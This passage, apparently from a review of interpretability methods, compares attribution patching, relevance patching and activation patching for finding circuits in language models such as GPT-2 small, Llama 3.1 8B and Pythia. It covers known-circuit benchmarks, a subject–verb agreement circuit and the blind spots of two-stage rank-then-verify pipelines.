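Information flow routes did as well here as the version of EAP-IG that performed best on the ordinary models. This supports the suspicion that the benchmark's main scores understate what information flow routes can find. Patching did worse than random. Noise alone is an unlikely explanation, because having too few prompts would normally push a score towards 0.5, not far below it. But this is one model and one task, and the random rankings, which should average 0.5, scored 0.44.

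Interventions also help to define the reference circuits in InterpBench, so these circuits are not a fully independent test of intervention methods. The training method rewards a network for responding to interchange interventions as the chosen algorithm would, and penalises effects from components outside the circuit. Compiled transformers avoid this problem because a program determines their weights directly. But even there, the example with the "x" characters shows that the correct circuit can depend on which ablation is used.

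It is also unclear how much these models resemble ordinary ones. The compiled transformer has two layers with one head each, and one head does nothing. A network trained to keep components outside its circuit from affecting its output is unlikely to contain many backup heads, opposing heads or components with several functions, which are the cases where patching and decomposition tend to disagree. Method rankings don't carry over reliably either, since patching came last on the known circuit and first on IOI in GPT-2 small. Known circuits are useful for catching mistakes in a method, but a good score on one is weak evidence that the method will work on a trained language model.

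### Estimating first and intervening second

Many researchers avoid choosing between the two approaches by estimating effects first and then patching the top candidates, a step Kramár and colleagues call verification. The estimates can be the wrong size as long as they put the important components on the shortlist, because patching provides the causal evidence.

Zhang and Wang use a second estimate for the second stage. They run attribution patching on every head and apply their curvature correction only where the reliability score is above a threshold. On IOI in GPT-2 small, a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting every head with 28% of the compute. But correcting every head lowered the error on the top five only from 18.1% to 12.0%, so selective correction still leaves an error of about 12.2%. Patching those five heads would take five forward passes per prompt and measure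 the effect of changing each head alone without error. Selective correction therefore makes more sense for improving a long ranking than for confirming a short list.

A first stage that needs little compute matters most for single neurons, because there are so many of them. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, and Arora and colleagues used relevance patching to rank them on a subject–verb agreement task. Their prompts included "The athlete that the managers like", which the model should continue with "does", not "do". They kept the top neurons and replaced the activations of all other MLP neurons with means. About 100 neurons were enough to control the verb. With about 200, the circuit behaved almost exactly like the full model, and ablating only those neurons did nearly as much damage as ablating every MLP neuron. The attention heads kept running throughout, so these counts cover only the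 MLPs' part of the mechanism.

Arora and colleagues found that much of the difference in circuit size between neurons and sparse autoencoder features came from what people had counted as a neuron. Earlier work had suggested that neurons were a poor basis for small circuits and that researchers needed the learned features. But circuits built from the entries of an MLP's output vector were about 100 times larger than those built from the activations inside the MLP. Relevance patching closed most of the remaining gap, using one backward pass instead of the ten used for integrated gradients.

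They then traced questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, 257 neurons had high scores. The researchers chose 23 with especially clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". They tested each group by multiplying its activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Scaling the "state" group didn't change the top answer, even though its neurons had high scores and a plausible role. Without these tests, that group would have looked as well supported as the others.

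Multiplying activations by −4 may push the model off-distribution, and the researchers chose a separate factor for each group. Their experiment with smaller changes is more convincing. They varied a single "say a capital" neuron between zero and twice its normal activation on 50 questions, and in most of them this switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

### A syntactic circuit from October 2026

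*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two stages to study how subject–verb agreement develops during training. It calls relevance patching a "hypothesis generator" and relies on interventions for its causal claims.

Their sentences come in pairs such as "The key to the cabinet", which needs the verb "is", and "The keys to the cabinet", which needs "are". At each stage of training, they ranked the MLP neurons at the subject and looked for the smallest group from the top of the ranking that passed two tests. Replacing the group's activations with means had to remove at least half of the model's preference for the right verb. Replacing them with activations from the other sentence in the pair had to move the preference at least halfway to that sentence's preference. Pythia-1B has 131,072 MLP neurons, so testing each one on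 400 pairs would take over 50 million runs per stage of training. Ranking the neurons first made it practical to follow this model and ten versions of Pythia-410M through training. The models learned agreement early, but the number of neurons needed generally kept falling afterwards.

In the finished Pythia-1B, the reduced circuit has 18 neurons and one attention head. The preference for the right verb, measured as a difference in log probability, was 3.48 in the intact model. Mean-ablating the circuit lowered it to 0.76, a fall of 78%. Swapping in activations from the other sentence gave −2.29, 83% of the way to a complete reversal. The circuit also worked on 80 examples from Wikipedia, with corresponding figures of 73% and 82%, but it failed on sentences with an added adverb.

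Yao and colleagues don't claim the circuit is complete. A second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about number. They also added by hand several neurons that the ranking had missed, mostly from an earlier search for neurons that write along directions learned by DAS. This gave them 21 candidates, and they then removed three as redundant.

### What the shortlist leaves out

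The second stage can't correct the estimate for a component that the first stage ranks too low to be tested. In attribution patching's IOI ranking for GPT-2 small, the underestimated head, head 11 in layer 4, is in 27th place. A researcher who patched the top 30 heads would find it, but one who stopped at 20 would not. The ranking doesn't show how many heads to patch.

Kramár and colleagues' statistical check, which puts an upper limit on the effects a ranking missed, helps with this kind of error. Suppose random groups of low-ranked components change the output by an average of 0.30 when they include a certain neuron and 0.10 when they don't. The neuron's effect is then probably about 0.20, whatever the original estimate was.

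But the limit applies to effects in an otherwise working model. The name movers rank near the top, so they wouldn't be in the random groups, and their backups would stay mostly dormant in every test. The check could correctly show that each backup has a small effect without showing that it can take over. To learn that, the researcher would have to rank the components again after removing the name movers, as in conditional co-ablation.

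The version of relevance patching that needs no contrasting prompt has the same limitation as attribution graphs, because it gives an inactive neuron a score of zero however much the neuron would matter if active. Some of the neurons in Yao and colleagues' circuit respond strongly to plural subjects and hardly distinguish singular nouns from other words. They entered the ranking because the scores were averaged over singular and plural sentences. Someone explaining only "The key to the cabinet" could easily miss them, even though activating them would push the model towards "are".

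Using several first-stage methods makes such omissions less likely, as the neurons from the DAS search show. Patching a few randomly chosen low-ranked components also helps. Neither is enough when the estimate and the test miss the same components. For example, gradients and single patches both miss two attention scores that can replace each other.
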